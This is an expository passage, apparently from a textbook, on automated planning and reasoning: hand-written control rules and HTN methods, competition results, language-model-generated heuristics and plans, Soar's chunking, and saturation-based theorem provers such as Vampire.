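TLPlan, which Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza developed in the 1990s, searches forwards from the initial state. A person can give it control rules, which restrict the sequences of states that the search may follow. The rules are formulas in temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". They can also refer to the goal. Two useful rules for the delivery domain are:

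```
always: if p is in the truck,
        then next: p is in the truck, or p is at its destination

always: if p and the truck are both at x, and x is not p's destination,
        then next: the truck is at x
```

The first rule prevents the truck from dropping a package along the way. The second prevents it from leaving a package behind.

TLPlan checks the rules one state at a time, using a procedure called progression. From a formula f and the current state s, it computes the formula that the next state must satisfy:

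```
progress(f, s)        = true or false, if f has no temporal operator
progress(next f, s)   = f
progress(always f, s) = progress(f, s) and (always f)
```

Suppose the truck has just loaded the package at A. Progressing the first rule leaves the original rule plus a requirement that the package be in the truck or at C in the next state. If the truck drives to B, the package is still in the truck and the search continues. If the truck then unloads at B, the requirement is false, so TLPlan discards that state and everything that could follow from it.

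In the delivery task, the two rules reduce the reachable states from 12 to the 7 along the six-step plan. With ten packages, the rules reduce about three million states to 4,095, which even a search with no heuristic can handle.

The rules refer to each package's destination, so they still work if the user changes a destination from C to B. But they contain assumptions that a person has to check. If the truck could hold only one package and two were waiting at A, the second rule would keep the truck there forever. If the goal were only to have the truck at C, the truck would have to load the package first for no reason.

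### Task decomposition

People can also supply knowledge by writing down procedures. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, the user gives the planner a task instead of a set of facts to make true. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, distinguish primitive tasks, which are ordinary actions, from compound tasks. A person writes methods that each replace a compound task with a list of smaller ones. The planner applies these methods until only actions remain, which form a plan if they can run in the resulting order.

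For the delivery task, the methods could be:

```
round-trip:      deliver package1 to C, go to A
deliver p to x:  go to where p is, load p, go to x, unload p
go to x:         if the truck is at x, do nothing
                 otherwise, drive to the next town on the way to x, then go to x
```

The truck starts where the package is, so the first "go" adds no action. The planner then adds load, two drives, unload and two more drives. It finds this six-step plan without searching, because the methods contain the strategy.

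SHOP2, an HTN planner from Dana Nau's group at the University of Maryland, generates the steps of a plan in the order they will run. *SHOP2* (2011) explains that the planner therefore has the complete current state at every step. Complicated conditions are easier to support because the planner can check them directly. Domain authors can also tell SHOP2 which parts of the search space to explore first.

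The methods also limit which plans the planner can find. With ten packages, a planner that applies the "deliver" method to each in turn makes ten round trips and takes 60 steps, although 24 are enough. To find the shorter plan, it needs another method that loads everything before leaving. A user who wants something the methods do not cover has to write new methods, whereas a user of a PDDL planner only has to write a new goal.

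Heuristics are still useful to planners that have methods. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that HyperTensioN won the first HTN track of the planning competition in 2020 without a heuristic. By 2023, however, planners that combined methods with computed heuristics won every track in which the tasks had a fixed order.

### The 2002 competition

Three entrants in the third International Planning Competition, held in Toulouse in 2002, used hand-written knowledge. TLPlan and TALPlanner used control rules, and SHOP2 used methods. Long and Fox, who organised the event, report how many problems each planner attempted and solved in *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (2011). The table shows the results for these three entrants and the three most successful automatic planners.

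| Planner | Source of guidance | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | hand-written methods | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | hand-written control rules | 894 | 894 |
| TALPlanner | hand-written control rules | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | automatic | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | automatic | 508 | 331 |
| FF | automatic | 284 | 237 |

These figures probably understate the advantage of the hand-written knowledge. The organisers offered 508 problems to the automatic planners and 904 to the hand-tailored planners, and the additional problems were mostly larger. But FF, an automatic planner, solved 70 of the 76 problems it tried from those meant for the hand-tailored planners, so an automatic planner could solve some of the large ones.

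The hand-tailored planners had their clearest advantage in a set of satellite problems with trivial stated goals. In most cases each satellite only had to end up pointing in a certain direction, but the organisers scored plans by how much data the satellites collected. FF met the goals with short plans that collected no data, and MIPS collected some after careful adjustment. TLPlan and SHOP2 collected far more, because the people who wrote their rules understood that the purpose was to collect data.

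Long and Fox also wanted to measure how much effort the rules took to write, but found no useful way to do so. They describe competitors studying the domains, guessing at rules and testing them in intense sessions over two months. One competitor said that the results would have been much worse with less time, and that more time would have allowed better plans. Long and Fox concluded that it was impossible to separate a planner's contribution from that of its rules. The competition supports Feigenbaum's claim about the power of knowledge, but it does not show how much effort was needed to supply that knowledge.

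### Heuristics from a language model

Knowledge can also take the form of a heuristic for one domain. For the delivery task, a person could write a heuristic that adds the number of remaining loads and unloads to the distance the truck still has to drive, including the trip home. This estimate is always exact and falls by one with each step of the plan, from 6 to 0, so the search avoids the bench that occurs with h+.

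Researchers have long tried to avoid writing such functions by hand. In the competition's Learning Track, a planner receives training tasks from a domain, has up to 24 hours to learn from them, and then attempts new, mostly larger tasks. Soar learns rules from its own problem solving. Language models can instead write the heuristic as a program.

Corrêa and colleagues, whose Spanner result showed how a generated heuristic could succeed where six general ones failed, tested eight domains from the 2023 Learning Track. Their method has four steps:

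1. They give a language model the domain file, the smallest and largest training tasks, heuristics for two other domains, some of the planner's code and a checklist of common mistakes.
2. They send the same prompt 25 times and collect 25 candidate heuristics in Python.
3. They run a greedy best-first search with each candidate on 99 training tasks, with a limit of five minutes per task. They keep the candidate that solves the most, and use speed to break ties.
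4. They run the chosen heuristic on 90 test tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. The language model had no part in the search. A poor heuristic could slow the planner but could not make it return an invalid plan.

The experiments used Pyperplan, a simple teaching planner in Python. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues ran several traditional heuristics in Fast Downward, whose C++ code is much faster. The best of them was h-add. They also tested a heuristic that a statistical method had learned from training tasks. The numbers of test tasks solved were:

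| Domain | Pyperplan, no guidance | Pyperplan, FF heuristic | Pyperplan, DeepSeek R1's heuristics | Fast Downward, h-add | Fast Downward, learned heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 6 | 24 | 66 | 44 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 31 |
| Floortile | 1 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Miconic | 30 | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 12 | 28 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 24 | 31 | 30 | 33 | 38 |
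| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 73 |
| Transport | 8 | 29 | 59 | 51 | 28 |
| **Total of 720** | **120** | **243** | **373** | **324** | **371** |

In Pyperplan, when only the heuristic differs, search with the general-purpose FF heuristic solves 123 more tasks than blind search, and search with DeepSeek R1's domain-specific heuristics solves 130 more than with FF.

The gains vary by domain. Pyperplan solves fewer tasks with DeepSeek's heuristics than with the FF heuristic in Floortile, where robots paint tiles and cannot cross wet paint, and slightly fewer in Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes through a maze. The faster planner solves more tasks with DeepSeek's heuristics than with h-add in three domains, the same number in one and fewer in four. Spanner accounts for 40 of the 49 tasks in their overall lead.

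Some of the programs were simple. The one for Blocksworld adds 1 for each block in the goal that is out of place, plus 2 for every block on top of it. A simple program can be more useful than an accurate one. In Rovers, the search examined more states with DeepSeek's heuristic than with FF's, but it solved more tasks because it evaluated each state faster.

Results depended on the language model. The heuristics from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 305 tasks and those from DeepSeek V3 solved 283, while those from a small model derived from DeepSeek R1 solved 214, fewer than FF. Most of the benefit of generating several candidates came from the first five.

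DeepSeek R1's 25 candidates cost about $0.77 per domain and took five to seven hours. This greatly weakens the old reply to Feigenbaum. The knowledge must still be rebuilt for each domain, but a language model can now do it for less than a dollar, plus the computing time to test the candidates. People wrote the general prompt once and wrote no rules for the eight domains. However, they had to supply the training tasks, and the domains are well known and probably appeared in the model's training data.

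### Counterexamples and proofs

A score on training tasks shows which candidate is best, but not why the others failed. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) instead gave the model an exact requirement, that the heuristic be direct. They call a heuristic direct if a planner can always move to a neighbouring state with a lower estimate and reach the goal by repeating such moves. Hill climbing with a direct heuristic never gets stuck, so the planner needs no search.

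A program checks each candidate on the training tasks and stops at the first state where the requirement fails. It returns that state and its neighbours, with their estimates, and the language model repairs the heuristic. One failure in Blocksworld involved two blocks that had to swap places. The initial heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave an estimate of 4. It counted the blocks as being in each other's way only after one was lifted, which raised the estimate to 5, so every first move looked wrong. The repaired heuristic counts this mutual blocking from the start, so the estimate begins at 6 and falls to 5 when a block is lifted.

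With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the repair method solved an average of 623 of 900 test tasks across ten domains by hill climbing alone. The older method of generating 25 candidates solved 573 with the same model and a full greedy search, and the FF heuristic solved 298. Pereira and colleagues needed an average of 3.4 candidates per domain. They had checked the requirement only on small training tasks, but hill climbing got stuck in just one of 2,700 test runs. The other unsuccessful runs ran out of time. The older method was still better in Blocksworld and slightly better in Satellite and Rovers.

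None of these heuristics can guarantee an optimal plan, because they may overestimate. To rule this out, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write both a heuristic and a proof that it never overestimates. Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified the proof. It has to establish two properties:

```
h(s) = 0               for every goal state s
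h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′)    for every action a that leads from s to s′
```

The second property means that an action can lower the estimate by at most its own cost. The estimate is zero at the end of any plan, so at the beginning it cannot exceed the plan's total cost.

In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. The model's heuristic is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number aboard and F is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, while a passenger already aboard only has to leave. Moving the lift reduces F by at most 1. Every action therefore lowers the estimate by at most 1, and each action costs 1.

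With these heuristics, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281 of 900 tasks in ten competition domains. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. Most of the gain again came from the Spanner domain, but LeanPlan also led without it, by 209 to 191. Scorpion did better in four domains: Miconic, Satellite, Sokoban and Transport. Pereira and colleagues also created three new domains that GPT-5.6 Sol could not have seen in public training data. LeanPlan solved 67 of the 270 tasks in these domains and Scorpion solved 51, which is good evidence that the model was not just recalling known heuristics. Writing and proving a heuristic cost about $17 per domain and took 70 minutes.

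The proofs depend on assumptions about each domain, such as that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it starts and rejects any task that violates them. It rejected 3 of the 1,170 test tasks. The checks also found a mistake in a published Floortile training task, which listed an occupied tile as clear.

In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write a program that chooses which parts of a problem to put in pattern databases. The resulting estimates never exceed the true cost, whatever the program chooses, so the method doesn't need a new proof for each domain. It matched or beat the best of five comparison methods in four of seven domains.

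Other researchers have applied language models to different kinds of planning knowledge:

- **Task decomposition.** Meneguzzi and colleagues used nine models to write heuristics for HTN planning. A setup that they fixed in advance solved more problems than either general heuristic in the same planner. Only the best result from all the models, chosen in hindsight, matched the leading planner, PANDA.
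- **Numbers.** Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, asked for heuristics for problems with numerical variables. Their best setup solved 247 of 360 competition problems, and the best single conventional planner solved 217. A combination of six conventional heuristics, chosen after seeing the results, solved 295. People also had to translate every domain into the programming language Rust.
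- **Whole planners.** Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026), in *GenePlan*, had a model write and improve a complete Python planner for each domain. On a scale where 1 is best, the plans scored 0.91 on average for quality, against 0.93 for leading general planners. The cost was $1.82 per domain.

Language models can also improve domain-independent heuristics, but so far the gain is smaller. The best one that Gestrin and Seipp evolved solved 368 of 720 test tasks, compared with 352 for h-add and 350 for FF's heuristic, an improvement of about 5% over FF. In Pyperplan, the heuristics that DeepSeek R1 generated for single domains solved more than 1.5 times as many tasks as FF's heuristic, and those from Gemini 3.1 Pro solved roughly twice as many. The test sets differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that domain-specific knowledge still matters a great deal.

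### Language models that plan directly

A language model can also read a PDDL task and write the plan itself. Corrêa and colleagues compared several models with three planners on new tasks from eight domains in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, their study of scrambled names. Two of the planners, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won the 2023 competition's tracks for plan quality and speed. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

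| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
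| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **Total of 360** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the most tasks overall, but Scorpion Maidu did better in four of the eight domains. Gemini did best where plans repeat the same pattern of actions, such as making and serving sandwiches in Childsnack. It solved about half as many Rovers tasks as the planners.

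Gemini solved almost as many tasks when the names were scrambled, but its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domain anyway. For example, it identified Sokoban from the way objects moved on a grid. Knowledge from its training may have helped it in the four domains it recognised. In the four it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total with scrambled names, so most of its success there did not depend on recognising names or familiar puzzles.

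Progress has been fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. OpenAI has since released newer models, including the one that wrote LeanPlan's heuristics, so these totals are not the limit of what language models can do. Some abilities may improve more slowly than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on questions about parts of the planning process. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about which actions are possible and what they do. They helped much less with questions about which facts some plan could make true and which facts every plan must make true along the way.

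Planning directly with a language model also takes much more memory than running a conventional planner. The conventional planners in the comparison used one processor core and 8 GiB of memory, and they solved some tasks in seconds. DeepSeek R1, one of the language models tested, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. A language model may also return an invalid plan or miss one that exists, so its output needs checking. Even a valid plan may not be optimal, and Corrêa and colleagues note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

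Having a model write a heuristic takes much less computation than having it plan every task. On the eight domains that both studies used, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of tasks by planning directly, and hill climbing in Pyperplan with its direct heuristics solved 69%. The studies used different tasks, but with a similar range of sizes. Gemini had to work through every task when planning directly, whereas for the heuristics it wrote a few short programs per domain and the search ran on an ordinary processor.

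## Subgoals and learned rules in Soar

Soar can write its own rules, whereas control rules and generated heuristics come from outside the planner. It does this by recording what it worked out each time its existing rules failed to settle a decision. John Laird and Allen Newell built the first version in 1982, and Paul Rosenbloom soon joined them. They wanted knowledge about a task to be enough to make the program follow a suitable search method, so that they wouldn't have to choose one for each task.

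### Decisions and impasses

Like GPS, Soar treats every task as a search through states, using operators. It stores all its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986), in *Soar*, describe a decision cycle with two phases:

1. **Elaboration.** Every rule whose conditions match the current situation fires, and rules keep firing until none has anything to add. They can add facts, propose operators, and add preferences such as "this operator is better than that one".
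2. **Decision.** A fixed procedure, which contains no knowledge about any task, uses the preferences to choose the next operator or state.

A preference can mark an option as acceptable, rejected, best or worst, or compare it with another option as better, worse or indifferent. No rule takes priority over the others, so a person can add a new rule without rewriting the rest.

Sometimes the preferences do not settle the choice, and Soar reaches an impasse. The 1986 version has four kinds:

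- **Tie.** Several options remain, and Soar has no preference between them.
- **Conflict.** The preferences contradict each other, for example by making each of two operators better than the other.
- **No-change.** The cycle ends with nothing new selected, often because no rule describes how to carry out the chosen operator.
- **Rejection.** Soar has rejected its current choice and has no other option.

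At every impasse, Soar creates a subgoal to find the missing knowledge. It works on the subgoal with the same decision cycle, so it can reach another impasse and create a further subgoal. Laird and colleagues call this universal subgoaling, because any decision can become a problem to solve. GPS, by contrast, had only three types of goal, none of which was to choose an operator from the table of connections.

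If nobody has supplied knowledge for dealing with an impasse, Soar falls back on 52 general rules. When the impasse is a tie between options, these rules make Soar try each one on a copy of the current state and compare the results.

### A tie in the eight-puzzle

The eight-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty cell on a three-by-three board. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the empty cell. In this example, the start and goal are:

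```
Start      Goal
2 8 3      1 2 3
1 6 4      8 _ 4
7 _ 5      7 6 5
```

Seven rules define the puzzle for Soar. A person also supplies a way to score moves: 1 for putting a tile where the goal has it, −1 for taking a tile out of its goal position, and 0 otherwise. Soar then chooses its first move as follows:

1. A rule proposes three moves: 6 down, 7 right and 5 left. No rule compares them, so there is a tie.
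2. Soar creates a subgoal to choose between the moves, and the general rules propose evaluating each one. No rule can evaluate a move directly, which causes a no-change impasse and a second subgoal.
3. In the second subgoal, Soar moves the 6 down on a copy of the board. The 6 is now where the goal has it, so the move scores 1. Soar evaluates the other two moves in the same way, and each scores −1.
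4. Rules turn the scores into preferences, making "6 down" better than the others. The tie is over, so Soar ends the subgoal and makes the move on the real board.

Repeating this procedure at every state amounts to hill climbing, the method that HSP used. But no one gave Soar a hill-climbing program. The behaviour follows from the scores and the preference for higher ones. Other pieces of knowledge lead to other weak methods:

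| What Soar knows about the task | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a state's value until it reaches the goal | Depth-first search |
| A move that puts a tile in its goal position is best | Means-ends analysis |
| An opponent makes every other move | Minimax, which assumes that the opponent will choose the best reply |
| The only operator produces candidate solutions | Generate and test |

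Laird and colleagues obtained more than twenty methods in this way. Each needs little extra knowledge because all are forms of search through states, which Soar already provides. A person still has to supply the knowledge that produces a suitable method.

A poor way of scoring states produces a poor method. For example, if Soar scores states in the delivery task by counting unmet goals, driving away from A raises the count, while loading or unloading the package there leaves it unchanged. Soar will then load and unload the package forever unless another rule prevents it from undoing moves.

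### Turning a subgoal into a rule

When Soar finishes a subgoal, it stores the result as a new rule. This is called chunking, after a psychological theory of how people group information in memory. In the eight-puzzle, evaluating "6 down" produces a rule in four steps:

1. **Start from the result.** The result is the score of 1. The rule that produced it had checked that the 6 was in its goal position on the copied board.
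2. **Trace back.** The copied board did not exist before the subgoal, so Soar looks for the rule that put the 6 there. This rule had checked which cell was empty and which tile was next to it.
3. **Keep the earlier facts.** Facts that existed before the subgoal become the conditions of the new rule. Soar leaves out anything that did not contribute to the result, such as the positions of the other tiles.
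4. **Generalise.** Soar replaces the particular tile and cells with variables.

In plain English, the new rule is:

```
If    Soar is evaluating a move of tile t into cell c,
      c is empty and next to t,
      and the goal has t in c,
then  the move scores 1.
```

The rule applies to any tile, because no rule in the trace checked the tile's number. It also refers to the goal without naming a particular goal position, so it remains useful if the user changes the goal. Soar also forms rules from the subgoal for the tie. In similar situations, these rules create the preferences directly, so the impasse does not occur. Some SAT solvers learn in a related way, by tracing a contradiction back to the choices that caused it.

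How general a learned rule is depends on how a person represented the task. In another experiment, Soar learned 35 sequences of moves that together solve the eight-puzzle from any solvable starting position. It needed 112 rules when the description recorded which tile number was in each square. It needed 61 when the description recorded how each tile's position related to its destination and the goal test was slightly changed. Those 61 rules also worked for rotated and reflected patterns of tiles.

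### Early measurements

Laird and colleagues first measured chunking on the eight-puzzle. Without learning, Soar examined 20 states on the way to the solution. With learning on, it examined 15, because rules learned during the first few moves helped with later ones. On a second attempt at the same puzzle, it examined 10. Learning also transferred between puzzles, though the gain was much smaller than from repeating the same one. Rules learned from a puzzle with a different start and goal reduced the original 20 states to 16.

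A larger test used R1, an expert system that Digital Equipment Corporation relied on to configure its computers. R1 had about 3,300 rules, and its job included placing each component so that power and cabling were adequate. R1-Soar covered part of this job. Its basic version had rules for the physical steps of configuring a computer but no advice about which steps to prefer. The researchers then added this advice by hand and ran every version with and without learning. The table shows the number of decision cycles for one small order.

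| Hand-written advice | No learning | While learning | Same order again | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 rules | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 rules | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

On the first attempt, two well-chosen rules from a person helped more than the 59 rules Soar learned along the way. But the learned rules required no expert and reduced the work by 72%. The drop to 7 cycles is less impressive because Soar was repeating an order it had just completed.

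A later version, covering about a quarter of what R1 did, gives a better idea of transfer because it configured 15 typical orders while keeping everything it learned. The first round of learning reduced the average number of cycles by 14%, mostly through rules that helped later in the same order. Repeating the orders after two rounds of learning brought the total reduction to 84%. Learning on one order had little effect on the others, partly because many of the hand-written rules checked for specific numbers when they could have compared two values. The learned rules inherited these checks, so they rarely applied to other orders.

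### When learning makes Soar slower

Counting decision cycles leaves out the time Soar spends checking its rules against the current situation, and a learned rule can take more time to check than it saves. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) measured this on eight tasks in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*. An action here is a single change a rule makes to Soar's working memory.

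| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Route on a grid | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 |
| Water jugs | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 |
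| Farmer's river crossing | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 |

A speed-up below 1 means that learning made Soar slower. In the magic square task, Soar took four times as long after learning only five rules. Tambe and colleagues call such rules expensive chunks. They found these chunks in only these four of the several dozen tasks tried in Soar, but a new task could also produce them.

A learned rule can be slow to match because its conditions contain variables. Suppose every town on a delivery map has roads to four others, and Soar learns a rule for a route of six roads. The conditions are that the truck is at x1, a road joins x1 to x2, another joins x2 to x3, and so on to the destination. To match the rule, Soar has to find towns that fit these conditions. There are 4 possibilities for the first road, 16 for the first two, and 4^6 = 4,096 for all six. The original search may have tried only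 a few of these because it used knowledge about which roads to prefer. Chunking leaves this knowledge out of the trace, and Soar cannot use any knowledge to guide the matching or stop it early. Matching is NP-hard in the worst case.

Steven Minton had met the same difficulty with PRODIGY, a planner that also learned rules from its own searches. Researchers call it the utility problem. Minton's solution was to estimate the value of each rule and discard those with a negative value:

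```
utility = average saving × how often the rule applies − average cost of matching
```

This can remove a bad rule only after the solver has spent time matching it. Tambe and colleagues instead restricted the rule language so that each property of an object can have only one value. Matching time then grows at most in proportion to the number of conditions. On the delivery map, a town could no longer have four values for "road" and would need separate properties such as "road north" and "road east", each leading to one town. There would then be at most one way to match each condition.

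The restriction makes learned rules less general. A rule for driving north twice no longer covers driving east twice, so Soar has to learn each separately. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* notes that the restriction can require many more rules for the same tasks, and aims for the weaker guarantee that using a learned rule never takes more computation than the problem solving that produced it.

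A large number of rules could also slow Soar down, even if each one is quick to match. So far this seems less serious. Laird and Rosenbloom report in *In Pursuit of Mind* that one system, Dispatcher-Soar, learned over 10,000 rules without any slowdown in matching.

### When a learned rule is wrong

A learned rule can also be too general. Suppose Soar solves the delivery task with one package and learns that driving to B is the best action once the package is in the truck. The trace includes no check for other packages, because there were none. In the ten-package task, this rule would fire after the first package was loaded, and the truck would leave the other nine behind. Overgeneral rules sometimes led R1-Soar down the wrong search path. It recovered each time, but lost time doing so.

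Even a correct learned rule can supply one solution and so keep Soar from finding a better one that the original search could have reached, as Tambe and Rosenbloom describe in *On the Masking Effect*. For example, if a new road opened directly from A to C, a rule for driving through B would still fire, so there would be no impasse and Soar would not search for a shorter route.

By 2022, Soar's developers had completely rewritten chunking. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, Laird (2022) reports that the new version produces rules that are correct relative to the reasoning in the subgoal, and as general as possible without being overgeneral. Laird also reports that it saves far more time than it takes. But if the reasoning in the subgoal is bad, the rule will be bad too. In the load-and-unload example, chunking could work correctly and still turn Soar's mistaken preference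 for unloading into a permanent rule.

### Soar today

The 2022 version keeps the basic design, with some changes. Laird lists three kinds of impasse: no operator to choose from, a tie or conflict between operators, and an operator that Soar cannot carry out immediately. The program can also store facts and past experiences in separate memories, which reduces the number of items that rules have to match.

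Soar can also learn from rewards. Some rules give an operator a number that estimates its future reward, and Soar adjusts the number with experience. It uses these estimates only when its other preferences do not settle a choice, so a robot can have a fixed rule against collisions and learn the rest by trial and error. Chunking does not work on decisions that depend on these numbers, because the same situation might lead to a different choice next time.

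Developers have used Soar for robots, computer games and large military simulations. These applications all run on the same architecture, but someone has to supply the initial rules for each one. Language models can now help write them. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn descriptions in ordinary language into working Soar rules and then refine them. The models get a reference library of 13 modules on topics from rule syntax to impasses. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) studies similar translation for Soar and for ACT-R, an architecture that researchers use mainly to model human thought.

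These initial rules need careful checking because chunking can guarantee only that a new rule is consistent with the reasoning that produced it. A language model's mistake could therefore spread into everything Soar learns from that rule.

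## First-order theorem provers and their strategy schedules

Theorem provers for first-order logic need a way to guide their deductions, a problem McCarthy left open for the advice taker. First-order logic can describe objects, relations and functions, and it allows claims that begin "for every" or "there is". A prover takes axioms and a conjecture as input, so the same program can attempt a theorem in algebra or a question about delivery trucks.

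Two of the best-known provers are E, by Stephan Schulz, and Vampire, which several European universities develop. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) explains Vampire's two phases. Vampire first negates the conjecture and converts it and the axioms into clauses. If something exists according to an axiom, Vampire gives it a new name. It then derives further clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which is false because it contains nothing that could be true. This contradiction proves that the conjecture is true whenever the axioms are.

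### Resolution and unification

J. Alan Robinson published resolution, the basic rule of inference, in 1965. From "P or Q" and "not P or R", it infers "Q or R", because R must be true if P is true, and Q must be true if P is false.

Unification finds the most general way to fill in the variables in two statements so that they become identical. For example, truck-at(C, s) matches truck-at(x, result(a, t)) if x is C and s is result(a, t). Some earlier provers filled in the variables with specific objects first and then looked for a contradiction. If a problem contains functions, there are infinitely many ways to do this, because functions can be nested without limit, as in result(a, result(b, …)). Unification covers all of these cases in one step.

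The proof below uses the situation calculus to show that the truck in the delivery task can reach C. The conjecture is that the truck is at C in some situation, so its negation is that the truck is at C in no situation.

| | Clause | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | truck-at(A, s0) | axiom |
| 2 | not truck-at(A, s), or truck-at(B, result(drive-A-to-B, s)) | axiom |
| 3 | not truck-at(B, s), or truck-at(C, result(drive-B-to-C, s)) | axiom |
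| 4 | not truck-at(C, s) | negated conjecture |
| 5 | not truck-at(B, s) | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | not truck-at(A, s) | 2 and 5 |
| 7 | empty clause | 1 and 6 |

### Answers and plans from proofs

Cordell Green's question-answering system QA3, from the late 1960s, could extract an answer from a proof like this. Green attached an extra statement to the negated conjecture, making clause 4 "not truck-at(C, s), or answer(s)". Each resolution step fills in more of s, and the proof now ends with:

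```
answer(result(drive-B-to-C, result(drive-A-to-B, s0)))
```

This reads, from the inside out, as a plan to drive from A to B and then from B to C. The same technique can answer a question such as "Where is the package?" by returning the town that completes the proof.

The frame axioms that held back Green's planner also let a prover derive far too many facts. In the delivery task, eight of the ten actions do not affect whether the truck is at A. If the truck starts at A, a prover can therefore derive that it is still there in eight situations after one action, 64 after two and 262,144 after six. Each of these facts concerns a different situation, so the prover cannot delete any of them as duplicates. A general prover also has no basis for ranking them below the facts that lead to a plan.

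### The saturation loop

Modern provers organise the search as a loop. Vampire keeps active clauses, which it has already combined with each other, separate from passive ones, which are still waiting. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick a passive clause and make it active.
2. Combine it with the active clauses in every way that the rules allow.
3. Simplify the new clauses and delete any that are redundant.
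4. Add the rest to the passive clauses.

The loop ends when Vampire derives the empty clause, runs out of passive clauses or reaches its time limit. A clause is redundant if, for example, another clause already covers it. Once Vampire has "the truck is at A", it can delete "the truck is at A, or the package is at C".

Equality needs its own rule. A prover could treat "equals" as an ordinary relation with axioms for substitution, but those axioms combine with almost everything. Superposition instead replaces terms directly, and only in one direction, from larger terms to smaller ones under a fixed ordering. Suppose the axioms are:

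```
(x · y) · z = x · (y · z)
inverse(w) · w = 1
1 · z = z
```

The prover can unify x · y in the first equation with inverse(w) · w in the second. This gives 1 · z = inverse(w) · (w · z), which the third equation simplifies to z = inverse(w) · (w · z). The prover can then shorten later clauses by using this result to cancel an element with its inverse.

Vampire now goes beyond pure first-order logic. In one example, Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues use it to prove that the total of two joined lists of numbers equals the sum of their separate totals. This requires induction over lists. When Vampire derives a clause about a list, it can add the matching induction principle as new clauses and continue the loop. The proof has 19 lines, five of them from the input.

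### What completeness guarantees

Superposition is complete in the sense that if the conjecture follows from the axioms, the prover will eventually derive the empty clause, provided it never postpones a clause forever. There is no general limit on how long this takes, and some theorems have only very long resolution proofs.

If the conjecture does not follow, the prover may establish this by running out of passive clauses, or it may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide every case. Validity in first-order logic is therefore only semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every valid formula but cannot rule out every invalid one.

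The Equational Theories Project, a collaborative study of 4,694 algebraic laws, provides an unusually complete test. For each ordered pair of laws, the task is to determine whether the first implies the second. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) reports that Vampire proved all 8,173,585 true implications and refuted 13,854,295 false ones, leaving about a thousand unsettled. The saturation loop produced only 814 of the refutations. The rest came from a separate method that searches for finite counterexamples, which cannot refute every false implication because some have only infinite counterexamples.

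### Choices that the logic leaves open

Completeness leaves open which clause the prover picks next and which of the permitted inferences it uses. Vampire has about a hundred options for these decisions, and a full set of choices is called a strategy.

One choice is the term ordering, which determines the direction in which equations rewrite terms and restricts which parts of a clause can be used in an inference. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) measured its effect using 15,500 problems from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), the field's standard library. With a limit of about 12 seconds per problem, Vampire's default strategy solved 55.3%, while a strategy without the ordering restrictions solved 40.4%.

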